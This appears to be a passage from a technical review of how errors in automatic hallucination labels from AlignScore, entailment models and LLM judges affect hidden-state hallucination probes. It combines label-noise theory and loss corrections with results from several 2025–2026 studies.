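Higher agreement here doesn't make the correctness prompt better in general. The annotators used the same criterion, so any judge that follows it has an advantage. If the human labels measured faithfulness instead, most of GPT-5.4's 381 "false positives" might count as correct. The correctness prompt also drops the ban on outside knowledge. A judge has to know where the Mona Lisa hangs to tell the Louvre from the National Gallery, because the reference doesn't help. AlignScore has no instruction to change, and its only evidence is the two texts.

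### Removing the additions

The prompt comparison suggests that additions cause the false positives. Deleting the additions and checking whether the labels change is a more direct test. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled good and had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cut each one down to its core. It could delete words but not add, replace or reorder any. People then checked that each core still gave the same answer and rejected two of the 140. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

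GPT-5-mini labelled both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%) as hallucinated. Forty-five answers changed from "hallucinated" to "good", and only four changed the other way. For one of the 45, the reference was "Melbourne" and the original answer said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria".

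This is strong evidence that additions cause a large share of the false positives, since the shortened answers contain nothing new. But 28 answers got the label "hallucinated" in both versions. Some of these may still have contained extra details, because the human check didn't require every addition to be gone. Many of the deleted passages, such as greetings and remarks like "As a responsible and neutral AI assistant, I don't have personal opinions", weren't facts about the world, but a short reference can't support them either.

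Long answers were generally harder to label. Under the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Another 258 of the 900 answers were cut off by a length limit, and the judges agreed with the annotator even less often on these. Label errors therefore depend on length even when the criterion is right, which affects what a probe can learn from the labels.

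### What carries over to AlignScore

The entailment result doesn't transfer directly to AlignScore. Valjakka and colleagues didn't test AlignScore, and they limit their conclusions about entailment to the T5-11B model they used. Their study also covers only English questions with short references and answers from fairly small models. AlignScore and the T5-11B model define support in the same way, but how far the result applies to AlignScore depends on which text is treated as the claim.

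If the model's answer is the claim, AlignScore gives a graded estimate of its faithfulness to the reference. The T5-11B model scores the whole answer at once, so one unsupported detail can make the answer fail. AlignScore averages over sentences, so an answer can pass if most of its sentences are supported, but when the reference is only a few words long, most of them may be additions. In the removal experiment, additions made up about two thirds of the words in good answers. An answer with one supported sentence and two true additions would score about 0.33 and fail. If the addition is in the same sentence as the core answer, as in the Melbourne example, averaging doesn't help. We would therefore expect mostly false positives, though fewer than with the T5-11B model, which wrongly failed 94% of good answers.

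*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that missing support means something different depending on whether the answer or the reference is the claim. If the reference is the claim, as it is by default in LM-Polygraph, additions to the answer shouldn't lower the score, as the Marie Curie examples showed. The answer about the Louvre then passes, so the label is correct in the one case of the four where the two definitions disagree. The answer about the National Gallery also passes, which is a false negative under both definitions. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators would have labelled it hallucinated because it has a false detail, even though its core is correct.

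Both directions are likely to mislabel answers that make no claim about the question. "I am not sure" contains no false claim, so it counts as good under the correctness criterion. But it doesn't contain the reference, and the reference doesn't support it, so AlignScore should give it a low score in either direction. A probe trained on such labels could learn to treat honest uncertainty as a hallucination.

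Results for BARTScore, another metric in the study, suggest how much the direction matters. BARTScore uses a summarisation model to rate how probable one text is given another. Valjakka and colleagues ran it in both directions, using the best cut-off for each set of answers. Predicting the answer from the reference gave an average kappa of 0.34, with 155 false positives and 139 false negatives. Predicting the reference from the answer gave 0.41, with 90 false positives and 164 false negatives. The shift from false positives to false negatives fits the analysis above, but this is weak evidence about AlignScore because BARTScore measures probability rather than support.

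Evidence on AlignScore is more favourable than the T5-11B result suggests. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of scoring answers against references by comparing them with human judgements of 450 answers, each judged by four annotators. AlignScore and a prompted LLM judge agreed best with the annotators. Among answers on which all four annotators agreed, AlignScore clearly separated correct from incorrect ones, and its scores didn't depend on the answer's length. This lack of dependence on length would be expected if the reference was used as the claim, because additions to the answer would then not lower the score. It could also occur if the answers were too short to contain many additions.

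The third-best method in Santilli and colleagues' comparison was the recall version of ROUGE-L, the share of the reference's words that the answer contains in order. It is the word-overlap equivalent of using the reference as the claim. Santilli and colleagues point out that a model can exploit it by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one. For example, if the reference is "Leonardo da Vinci", the answer "Leonardo da Vinci, Michelangelo or Raphael" would get full marks.

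*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a smaller check with a similar result. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing any metric's scores, then measured how often each metric preferred the same answer. With 50 pairs per dataset, AlignScore, ROUGE-L and an LLM judge all seemed adequate for short answers, but judging long ones was much harder. Good agreement on short answers is only weak evidence that a metric catches false additions, because a three-word answer has no room for them. AlignScore labels for short trivia answers are therefore probably much better than the T5-11B result suggests, at least when the reference is used as the claim. When the answers are long, more errors can go unnoticed in that setting.

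### Where faithfulness is the goal

In summarisation, adding a true fact from outside the article is usually still a fault, because readers want to know what the article contains and the addition misrepresents it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination. It notes that some researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with world knowledge, while others use it to mean agreement with the source, which is the same as faithfulness. If a probe is meant to detect unfaithful summaries, and AlignScore uses the article as the context and the summary as the claim, then AlignScore targets the right property. Its errors then come from the encoder and the aggregation rule rather than from the definition.

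The same often applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant passages and a language model then answers from them. If a law firm's assistant is told to rely only on the firm's documents, it breaks that rule by adding a statement from its training data, even a true one. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), human annotators marked sentences as unfaithful if the retrieved text contradicted their claims or didn't mention them. Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, which the paper attributes to the long contexts.

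Some benchmarks combine both definitions under one label. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, counts an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it is factually incorrect, fabricated, unsupported or misleading. Its annotators reached a kappa of 0.92, higher than in Valjakka and colleagues' study. But kappa measures only whether annotators apply a definition in the same way, so two who both marked every true addition as a hallucination would agree perfectly. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark with automatic labels, also counts "unsupported content" as hallucination, and cautions that its labels are not a final judgement of factuality.

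Retrieval also weakens the link between faithfulness and truth in the other direction. Retrieved passages can be wrong or out of date, so an answer can be faithful and false. It can also name something that the passages really mention but that doesn't answer the question. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that true statements outside the retrieved text shouldn't count as hallucinations. Their method, FRANQ, uses AlignScore only to estimate whether a claim is faithful, then combines this with separate estimates of whether it is true:

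$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful}) \cdot P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful}) \cdot P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

Suppose AlignScore gives a claim 0.3, and the claim has a 95% chance of being true if it is faithful and a 70% chance if it isn't. The overall probability that it is true is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7, or about 78%. A cut-off of 0.5 on AlignScore alone would label this claim "hallucinated". For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues also put the question before the answer when scoring it, so that AlignScore has more than a bare name to check.

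## What does label error do to a probe in theory?

The effect of label error depends on whether the errors follow a pattern the probe can learn. If wrong labels are spread randomly among the good outputs and randomly among the hallucinated ones, the probe can still learn to rank outputs correctly, though it needs more data and a different cut-off. If wrong labels are more common for some kinds of output, such as long answers, the probe can learn the wrong ranking, and more data won't correct it.

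### Errors that depend only on the true label

The simplest model of label error is class-conditional noise, in which a good output has probability $a$ of being labeled "hallucinated" and a hallucinated output has probability $b$ of being labeled "good", regardless of the output's subject, length or wording.

Let $x$ be the probe's input, such as a hidden state, and let $h(x)$ be the true probability that an output with input $x$ is hallucinated. This is a probability because the hidden state may not fully determine whether the output is hallucinated. If 20 out of 100 outputs with nearly the same hidden state are hallucinated, $h(x)$ is 0.2.

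An output can get the label 1 in two ways. Either it is hallucinated and the labeller catches it, which has probability $(1-b)\,h(x)$, or it is good and the labeller flags it by mistake, which has probability $a\,(1-h(x))$. The sum is the probability of a label of 1:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = (1-b)\,h(x) + a\,(1-h(x)) = a + (1-a-b)\,h(x)$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the probe's output equals the share of 1s among the labels at $x$. A flexible enough probe, trained perfectly on unlimited data, therefore learns $\tilde{h}(x)$ instead of $h(x)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, it learns $0.3 + 0.6\,h(x)$.

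| True probability of hallucination | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

The probe's scores are in the right order whenever $a + b$ is below 1. If $a + b$ is 1, the probe gives every output a score of $a$, because good and hallucinated outputs are equally likely to get the label 1. If $a + b$ is above 1, the order is reversed, and swapping the two labels would improve them.

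The probabilities are wrong, however. A cut at 0.5 flags every output whose true probability of hallucination exceeds one third. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives the general formula for this threshold, $(0.5 - a)/(1 - a - b)$. Flagging only outputs that are more likely hallucinated than not would require a cut at 0.6 for this probe. The correct cut is 0.5 only if $a$ and $b$ are equal.

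AlignScore's measured error rates would shift the outputs much further. On the Wikipedia sentences in WiCE, $a$ was 0.513 and $b$ was 0.141. If these rates applied uniformly, the probe's output would range from 0.513 to 0.859, and a cut at 0.5 would flag everything. On the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN, $a$ was 0.015 and $b$ was 0.932. Under the same assumption, the output would range from 0.015 to 0.068, and the same cut would flag nothing. Both probes could still rank the texts correctly.

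A researcher doesn't need to know the error rates to maximise a probe's balanced accuracy or AUROC. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove that the classifier that scores best on either measure with the noisy labels also scores best on it with the true ones. To maximise balanced accuracy, the researcher sets the probe's threshold at the share of 1s among the training labels. If 20% of outputs are hallucinated, the example rates give 42% of them the label 1. A threshold of 0.42 then flags the outputs whose true probability of hallucination is above 0.2, as balanced accuracy requires. Menon and colleagues also give evidence that these two measures are essentially the only ones with this property when the error rates can take any values. Choosing a threshold to maximise F1, for example, generally requires knowing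 something about the rates.

### The cost in data

Noise also slows learning. In the example, two outputs with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 differ by 0.6, but their expected labels differ by only 0.36. The probe has to detect this smaller difference from labels that still vary randomly between 0 and 1.

Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a probe trained on noisy labels with a corrected loss can be than the best probe of its type. The main term of the bound contains the factor $1/(1-a-b)$. For a linear probe with weights of limited size, this term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting the factor takes $1/(1-a-b)^2$ times as many examples. The next table applies this to the example and to AlignScore's measured error rates.

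| Error rates | $a$ | $b$ | Factor | Noisy labels equivalent to 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.7 | 2,800 |
| AlignScore, average of 14 datasets | 0.216 | 0.373 | 2.4 | 5,900 |
| AlignScore on WiCE | 0.513 | 0.141 | 2.9 | 8,400 |
| AlignScore on AggreFact-CNN | 0.015 | 0.932 | 18.9 | 356,000 |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because the bound covers the worst case and AlignScore's errors are unlikely to be uniform. Still, they suggest that class-conditional noise is often tolerable. AlignScore could label 5,900 answers in about 18 minutes, not counting the time the language model needs to generate them.

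The last row is close to the point where labels stop being useful. If $b$ were 1 and $a$ were 0, every label would be "good", and the probe would have no examples of hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a related extreme in an idealised setting, where a detector sees an endless list of correct statements and must decide whether a language model ever produces an incorrect one. They prove that this is impossible for most collections of possible "worlds", but always possible if the detector also sees incorrect statements labelled as such. Their proofs assume error-free training data, so they don't show how many wrong labels a detector can tolerate.

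### Correcting the output or the loss

A researcher who knows $a$ and $b$ can train the probe as usual and then convert its output $p$ back:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With the example rates, an output of 0.42 becomes 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, the true probability. With limited data, the result can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, an output of 0.25 becomes about −0.08, which the researcher would round up to 0.

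Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss instead. Let $\ell_1$ be the ordinary loss for a given probe output when the label is 1, and $\ell_0$ the loss when the label is 0. The corrected losses are

$$\tilde{\ell}_1 = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_1 - b\,\ell_0}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}_0 = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_0 - a\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

Each formula subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, to allow for the chance that the label is wrong. Suppose the probe gives a model output a 0.8 probability of being hallucinated. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.223 if the label is 1 and 1.609 if it is 0. With the example rates, the corrected values are −0.008 and 2.303. If the output is hallucinated, it gets the label 1 with probability 0.9 and the label 0 with probability 0.1, so the expected corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.008) + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.223, the same as the ordinary loss with the true label. For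 a linear probe, the corrected cross-entropy is still convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2016) extends this method to more than two classes and calls it backward correction. The paper compares it with forward correction, which applies the noise to the probe's output during training. The researcher computes $a + (1-a-b)\,p$ from the probe's output $p$, and the loss compares this value with the noisy label. The best fit is where $p$ equals $h(x)$, so after training the researcher uses $p$ directly. Forward correction did better than backward correction in the paper's experiments on images and the sentiment of film reviews.

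Forward correction also helps linear probes, which may not be flexible enough to learn $\tilde{h}(x)$. The sigmoid function in a linear probe runs from 0 to 1, whereas the expected label in the example runs from 0.3 to 0.9, so even a probe that could fit the true probabilities exactly couldn't fit the noisy ones without the correction. Patrini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that even mild noise, with $a$ equal to $b$, can reduce a linear model to something close to random guessing. This is a worst case, but it means that label noise is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the probe can fit the noisy probabilities.

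All of these corrections need the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in applying such methods and proposes a loss that avoids it. Patrini and colleagues instead estimate the rates from the noisy labels alone. If some outputs are certainly good and others certainly hallucinated, the probe's lowest output is $a$ and its highest is $1 - b$. In the example, these are 0.3 and 0.9, which give the correct rates. But if no hidden state indicates a hallucination with more than 80% probability, the highest output is 0.78, and the estimate of $b$ is 0.22 instead of 0.1. Estimating the rates from a small human-labelled sample is more direct.

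### Errors that depend on the output

Class-conditional noise is a poor description of AlignScore. Its false positive rate is far higher on WiCE than on AggreFact-CNN, so a training set that mixed the two kinds of text would already violate the assumption. When the error rates also depend on properties of the output, the noise is feature-dependent. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the earlier formula still holds if $a$ and $b$ become functions of $x$:

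$$\tilde{h}(x) = a(x) + \left(1 - a(x) - b(x)\right) h(x)$$

The probe's output now depends on both the true probability and the error rates at $x$. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 for all answers, while $a$ is 0.05 for short answers and 0.5 for long ones. This could happen when AlignScore treats the model's answer as the claim, because a long answer is more likely to add true information that the reference lacks.

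| Answer | True probability | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.475 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58 |

The short answer is much more likely to be hallucinated, but the probe gives the long one a higher score. A long answer with a true hallucination probability of 0 still scores 0.5, which is higher than any short answer with a true probability below about 0.53. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags nearly all long answers.

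If the reference is the claim, as it is by default in LM-Polygraph, the bias may go the other way, because false additions to a long answer don't lower its score. Suppose $a$ is 0.05 for all answers, while $b$ is 0.1 for short answers and 0.5 for long ones. A long answer with a true probability of 0.8 then gets 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.41, which is less than the 0.475 for a short answer with a true probability of 0.5.

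More data can't correct either ranking, because they only bring the probe closer to $\tilde{h}(x)$, which is itself in the wrong order. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, work out how much this can cost. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the true ones at each point by the relative signal strength,

$$\frac{\tilde{h}(x) - 0.5}{h(x) - 0.5}$$

or 0 if this is negative. For a short answer with a true probability of 0.2, the probe's output is 0.22 and the strength is 0.28/0.3, or about 0.93. For a long answer with the same true probability, the output is 0.58, on the wrong side of 0.5, so the strength is 0. Where the strength is positive, more data help, though more slowly if it is small. Where it is 0, more data make the probe more consistently wrong.

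Suppose a researcher knows only that up to 30% of outputs may fall into the second group. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate less than 15 percentage points above the best possible one, however many labels it has. With enough data, ordinary training that ignores the noise guarantees an error rate at most 30 points above the best possible one, provided the probe can represent the best classifier for the noisy labels. More sophisticated methods can therefore improve little on this guarantee unless they make further assumptions or use other information. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) similarly finds a minimum error proportional to the noise level.

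Correcting with average error rates doesn't restore the correct order. If half of the answers in the first example are long, the average $a$ is 0.275. The output correction then turns 0.475 into 0.32 and 0.58 into 0.49, so the long answer still ranks higher. With separate rates for short and long answers, the correction recovers 0.5 and 0.2 exactly, but the researcher must know that length is the relevant property and measure the rates in each group.

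Some kinds of feature-dependent noise do less damage. Menon and colleagues' 2016 paper shows that if $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are equal and below 0.5, the probe's score stays on the correct side of 0.5, even if the error rate varies from one output to another. The ranking can still change. An output with a true probability of 0.7 and an error rate of 0.05 gets a score of 0.68, while one with a true probability of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.4 gets only 0.58. Equal rates seem unlikely for AlignScore, because its false positive and false negative rates differed widely on most of the datasets in the earlier table.

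The ranking stays the same if label errors are most common where the true probability is near 0.5 and become rarer as it approaches 0 or 1, provided the difference between the two error rates meets a further condition. Menon and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases. But an automatic scorer can also fail on easy cases, such as a plainly correct answer that adds a well-known fact.

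### What a probe learns from continuous scores

Training on a continuous target leads to a similar result, although such a target has no false positives or false negatives. If a probe must predict one number for all outputs with the same $x$, the mean of their targets gives the smallest average squared error. A probe trained with least squares therefore learns the expected score given $x$, not the probability that the output is true. The same prediction minimizes cross-entropy with soft labels.

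How the expected score relates to $h(x)$ depends on the scorer. Let $m_{\text{good}}$ be the average score of good outputs and $m_{\text{hall}}$ that of hallucinated ones. If the target is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the score, the probe learns

$$\mathbb{E}[1 - s \mid x] = (1 - m_{\text{good}}) + (m_{\text{good}} - m_{\text{hall}})\,h(x)$$

This is the formula for class-conditional noise, with $1 - m_{\text{good}}$ in place of $a$ and $m_{\text{hall}}$ in place of $b$. If good outputs average 0.85 and hallucinated ones 0.25, the probe learns $0.15 + 0.6\,h(x)$. This preserves the order of $h(x)$ as long as neither average varies with $x$ and good outputs have the higher average.

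If the average scores vary with $x$, the order can change, as it does with yes/no labels. Suppose good short answers average 0.9, good long ones 0.6, and hallucinated answers 0.2 at either length, and the target is one minus the score. A short answer with a 0.3 true probability of being hallucinated has an expected target of 0.31. A long answer with a true probability of 0.1 has a higher expected target, 0.44, although it is less likely to be hallucinated.

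Averaging over sentences can cause such differences even if the scorer scores every sentence correctly. When AlignScore treats the answer as the claim, a ten-sentence answer with one false sentence has an ideal score of 0.9 and so a target of 0.1. A false one-sentence answer has a target of 1, although both answers contain a hallucination. A probe trained on these targets learns the expected share of unsupported sentences, not the probability that the answer contains an error.

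### When a probe is better than its labels

A probe can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Suppose the hidden state fully reveals whether an output is hallucinated, so that $h(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and class-conditional noise mislabels 30% of good outputs ($a = 0.3$) and 10% of hallucinated ones ($b = 0.1$). The probe learns to return 0.3 for good outputs and 0.9 for hallucinated ones, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every output correctly. The label errors average out because, within each class, the hidden state doesn't indicate which labels are wrong.

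Menon and colleagues observed this effect with images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear model to distinguish 6s from 7s after flipping 30% of the training labels, mostly for digits near the boundary between the two classes. The model classified 94.5% of the test images correctly, measured against the true labels. With 45% of the labels flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while the Isotron, an algorithm that learns the shape of the output curve along with the weights, reached 81%. The conditions were favourable because Menon and colleagues had removed ambiguous digits beforehand and used noise that preserves the ranking.

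Zhu and colleagues tested a setup more like a hallucination probe. They trained a linear classifier on features from an existing image model, without adjusting for label noise, and achieved state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N, a set of images with noisy labels. This shows that a simple probe can work well with some realistic label noise, but a text scorer such as AlignScore may make different kinds of errors.

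Averaging also requires enough data. A linear probe on Llama 2-7B has 4,096 weights, so it can usually fit 1,000 training examples perfectly whatever their labels are. Without a penalty on large weights or some other restriction, it can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones. The compression step in SATRMD reduces this risk.

### When a probe copies the errors

If the hidden state does indicate which labels are likely to be wrong, the probe can lower its training loss by predicting those errors. In the example with short and long answers, it gives long answers higher scores. In the extreme case, where the hidden state fully determines the scorer's labels, a perfectly trained probe reproduces all of them, including the wrong ones.

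The probe can even learn the errors without learning anything about truth. Suppose the true probability of hallucination is 0.3 for every answer, so the hidden state contains no information about which answers are hallucinated. With the rates from the first length example, short answers get the label 1 about 31% of the time and long ones 62% of the time. A probe that detects only length would predict these labels better than chance, so it would look useful in a test with the same kind of labels.

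Some AlignScore errors should be hard to predict from a hidden state. The label of an answer that mentions Marie Curie's birthplace depends partly on whether the reference mentions it too, but the probe doesn't see the reference. If similar answers have references that differ in this way, the probe learns the average of their labels. A low score caused by a missing comma in "2000 ft" may also be too irregular for a simple probe to predict.

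Other errors depend on properties of the answer itself, such as its length, added details, expressions of uncertainty or stock phrases like "the document discusses". Hidden states very probably encode much of this information, because the language model computes them from the text so far and uses them to choose the next word. That choice depends on things like the answer's style, its topic and whether it is about to end. Probes are therefore likely to reproduce a substantial part of a scorer's errors. This is an inference from how language models work, since none of the theoretical papers discussed here tests it on hidden states.

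Length can also be a legitimate clue, so removing information about it from the probe's input could discard something useful. If each sentence independently has a 3% chance of being false, a one-sentence answer contains an error 3% of the time and a ten-sentence answer 26% of the time. A good probe should treat the longer answer as riskier, but we can't tell from the training labels alone how much of the difference between short and long answers comes from real hallucinations and how much from the scorer.

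## What happens to probes in experiments when their labels are wrong or changed?

Different labels can produce very different probes from the same language model and the same answers. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from AlignScore's mistakes, because studies that train on AlignScore judge the result with automatic metrics, while studies that add known errors to labels or correct existing errors use labels from sources other than AlignScore.

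### One probe, two targets

*Unconditional Truthfulness* comes closest to a controlled test of AlignScore as a training target. Its method, TAD, gives every token its own target. In one version, the target is based only on whether the token appears in the reference, and in the other it also uses the AlignScore of the whole answer. Both versions use the same answers, attention features and kind of regression. The table gives PRR for answers by Gemma 7b, with the result without AlignScore before each arrow and the result with it after.

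| Dataset | Task | PRR by ROUGE-L or accuracy | PRR by AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summaries | 0.502 → 0.541 | 0.257 → 0.380 |
| SamSum | Summaries | 0.329 → 0.353 | 0.263 → 0.349 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Summaries | 0.177 → 0.146 | 0.078 → 0.092 |
| PubMedQA | Long answers | 0.576 → 0.007 | 0.242 → 0.064 |
| MedQUAD | Long answers | 0.787 → 0.491 | 0.376 → 0.472 |
| TruthfulQA | Long answers | 0.563 → 0.505 | 0.294 → 0.368 |
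| CoQA | Short answers | 0.671 → 0.671 | 0.608 → 0.600 |
| SciQ | Short answers | 0.820 → 0.834 | 0.751 → 0.777 |
| TriviaQA | Short answers | 0.782 → 0.784 | 0.760 → 0.766 |

The team concludes that adding AlignScore usually helps with summarisation and harms question answering. For Gemma, almost all of the harm is in the long answers, since the versions with and without AlignScore differ by at most 0.026 on the three short-answer datasets.

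On CNN/DailyMail, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, adding AlignScore to the training target raises PRR when quality is measured with AlignScore and lowers it when quality is measured with ROUGE-L or accuracy. The probe may have learned AlignScore's errors along with its correct judgements, or AlignScore may simply be the better measure of quality. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because nobody labelled the answers by hand.

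ROUGE-L is a questionable measure for the long answers. An answer's total probability falls with every token the model adds, and ranking answers by this probability gives a PRR of −0.455 on PubMedQA and −0.454 on MedQUAD when ROUGE-L is the quality measure. Perplexity, which corrects for length, gives 0.527 and 0.801. ROUGE-L therefore seems to score longer answers higher on these datasets, so a probe could gain or lose a lot of PRR just by tracking length.

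The drop on PubMedQA is harder to explain by saying that the probe learned only to predict AlignScore, because such a probe should still have done well when measured by AlignScore, and there both measures fall. The same happened with Llama 8b's answers, where PRR fell from 0.429 to −0.018 by ROUGE-L and from 0.220 to 0.083 by AlignScore.

The collapse depends on the regression model. With Gemma's answers and a small neural network in place of linear regression, adding AlignScore lowered PRR by ROUGE-L from 0.564 to −0.059. With CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, PRR rose slightly, from 0.540 to 0.556. The AlignScore-based targets for PubMedQA must therefore have some value, since CatBoost learned a good detector from them. CatBoost also reversed part of the benefit for summaries, as adding AlignScore lowered its PRR by AlignScore on XSum from 0.215 to 0.146.

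The team also trained TAD on all the datasets except the one used for testing. For Llama 8b on PubMedQA, the version with AlignScore scored 0.179 by ROUGE-L this way, compared with −0.018 after training on PubMedQA itself. The team suggests that adding AlignScore worsens question-answering results because the probe overfits. Overfitting could explain the improvement without PubMedQA's own targets, but so could targets that are unsuitable for this one dataset.

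### Using AlignScore to choose good answers

SATRMD measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of good answers. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* compares computing the mean and covariance from only the good answers with computing them from all answers, using the token distances before any regression. Selecting good answers consistently helped, most of all on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, where it raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3.

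On both of these datasets, the selection rule was an AlignScore above 0.3. The gain shows that AlignScore separates better answers from worse ones well enough to be useful, at least by the paper's own measures. For TruthfulQA, though, the paper also uses AlignScore as the quality measure in its results. Even on MedQUAD, where the exact cut-off mattered most, choosing the wrong one hurt results much less than not selecting at all.

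On most datasets, training on 200 to 500 answers gave results only slightly below those from 2,000 to 5,000, with SamSum and MedQUAD as the exceptions. This would be expected if the labels are good, because a regression with about ten inputs doesn't need many examples. But extra data would also stop helping if the remaining errors were systematic, and PRR based on an automatic metric wouldn't show which explanation is right.

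Training a probe on AlignScore doesn't guarantee that the probe can predict AlignScore. On CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama 8b, SATRMD with the answer's probability as an extra input had a PRR of 0.016 when measured against AlignScore. Perplexity, which requires no training, reached 0.242.

### Planting errors in human labels

Anyone who starts with human labels can add errors on purpose and measure the damage exactly. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, from May 2026, does this with TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents. About 35% of the answers are hallucinated, in the sense of unfaithful to the documents. Two to six people labelled each sentence, and the majority vote supplies the "clean" labels. The paper compares these with four noisy sets:

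- **Weak supervision** uses the verdicts of an LLM judge.
- **Dissenting worker** picks annotators at random and restores all of their labels that the majority overruled.
- **Dissenting label** replaces randomly chosen final labels with a label from an annotator who disagreed.
- **Random flip** reverses labels at random.

The paper sets the noise at 15%, which is too low for weak supervision. The judge's labels match the human labels on only 74.9% of answers, so about a quarter of them are wrong.

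Three detectors use training labels. The few-shot detector is an LLM judge whose prompt includes three labelled examples that it previously got wrong. The researchers made the optimised prompt by running this prompt through an automatic prompt improver. The fine-tuned detector is Mistral-7B, trained on the whole training set. The next table gives their F1 on the same test answers, always with clean labels.

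| Training labels | Few-shot | Optimised prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Weak supervision | – | – | 0.643 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.692 | 0.675 | 0.638 |
| Dissenting label | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Random flip | 0.687 | 0.656 | 0.631 |

Only the fine-tuned detector got worse with every kind of noise, by 2.0 to 3.2 points. The prompted detectors use just a few labelled examples, so they aren't given most of the wrong labels. Like the fine-tuned detector, a hidden-state probe is fitted to all of its training labels.

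The paper's introduction describes sample-dependent noise in particular as a significant hindrance, but its results section reports no significant difference between that noise and random flips. The numbers support the latter. Random flips produced the lowest F1, although the fine-tuned detector's accuracy was slightly higher with them than with clean labels (73.2% and 72.7%). Differences this small are hard to interpret. If the test set had 1,000 answers, an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

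The damage from random flips is consistent with the theory. By the bound given earlier, flipping 15% of labels in both directions is like cutting the training set to about half its size, and this training set was already small. *Rethinking Evaluation* also cites work from 2022 in which BERT, a text encoder like the one in AlignScore, withstood random noise in text classification but not the sample-dependent noise of weak supervision. Methods designed to handle noisy labels didn't always help there and sometimes made results worse.

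The experiment in the weak supervision row comes closest to settling this section's question. It compared a detector trained on automatic labels with the same detector trained on human labels, testing both on human labels. Training on automatic labels instead of human ones lowered F1 by 2.0 points and accuracy by 2.6 points. But the automatic labels came from an LLM judge rather than AlignScore, and the detector reads text rather than hidden states. None of the studies discussed here makes the same comparison using a hidden-state probe and labels from a scorer such as AlignScore.

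Replacing the labels lowered the detector's score by only 2.0, but the detector had little accuracy to lose. It did poorly even with clean labels, given that calling every answer good would be right about 65% of the time. The detector trained on the judge's verdicts also did worse than the judge, with an F1 of 0.643 compared with 0.694, although in theory a detector can outperform its labeller by averaging out label errors.

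The judge also does worse on longer documents. Its F1 was 0.722 on documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.621 on longer ones. A detector trained on its verdicts therefore gets worse labels for long documents, which are already hard. Even with clean training labels, the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.702 on the shorter group to 0.504 on the longer one.

### Errors in the test labels

The same study keeps the training labels clean and adds noise to the test labels. The next table shows the resulting accuracies and adds two detectors that need no training labels: the plain LLM judge and SelfCheckGPT, which generates several more answers and checks whether they agree with the first.

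| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Few-shot | Optimised prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Weak supervision | 74.7% | – | 93.0% | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| Dissenting worker | 71.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| Dissenting label | 69.2% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
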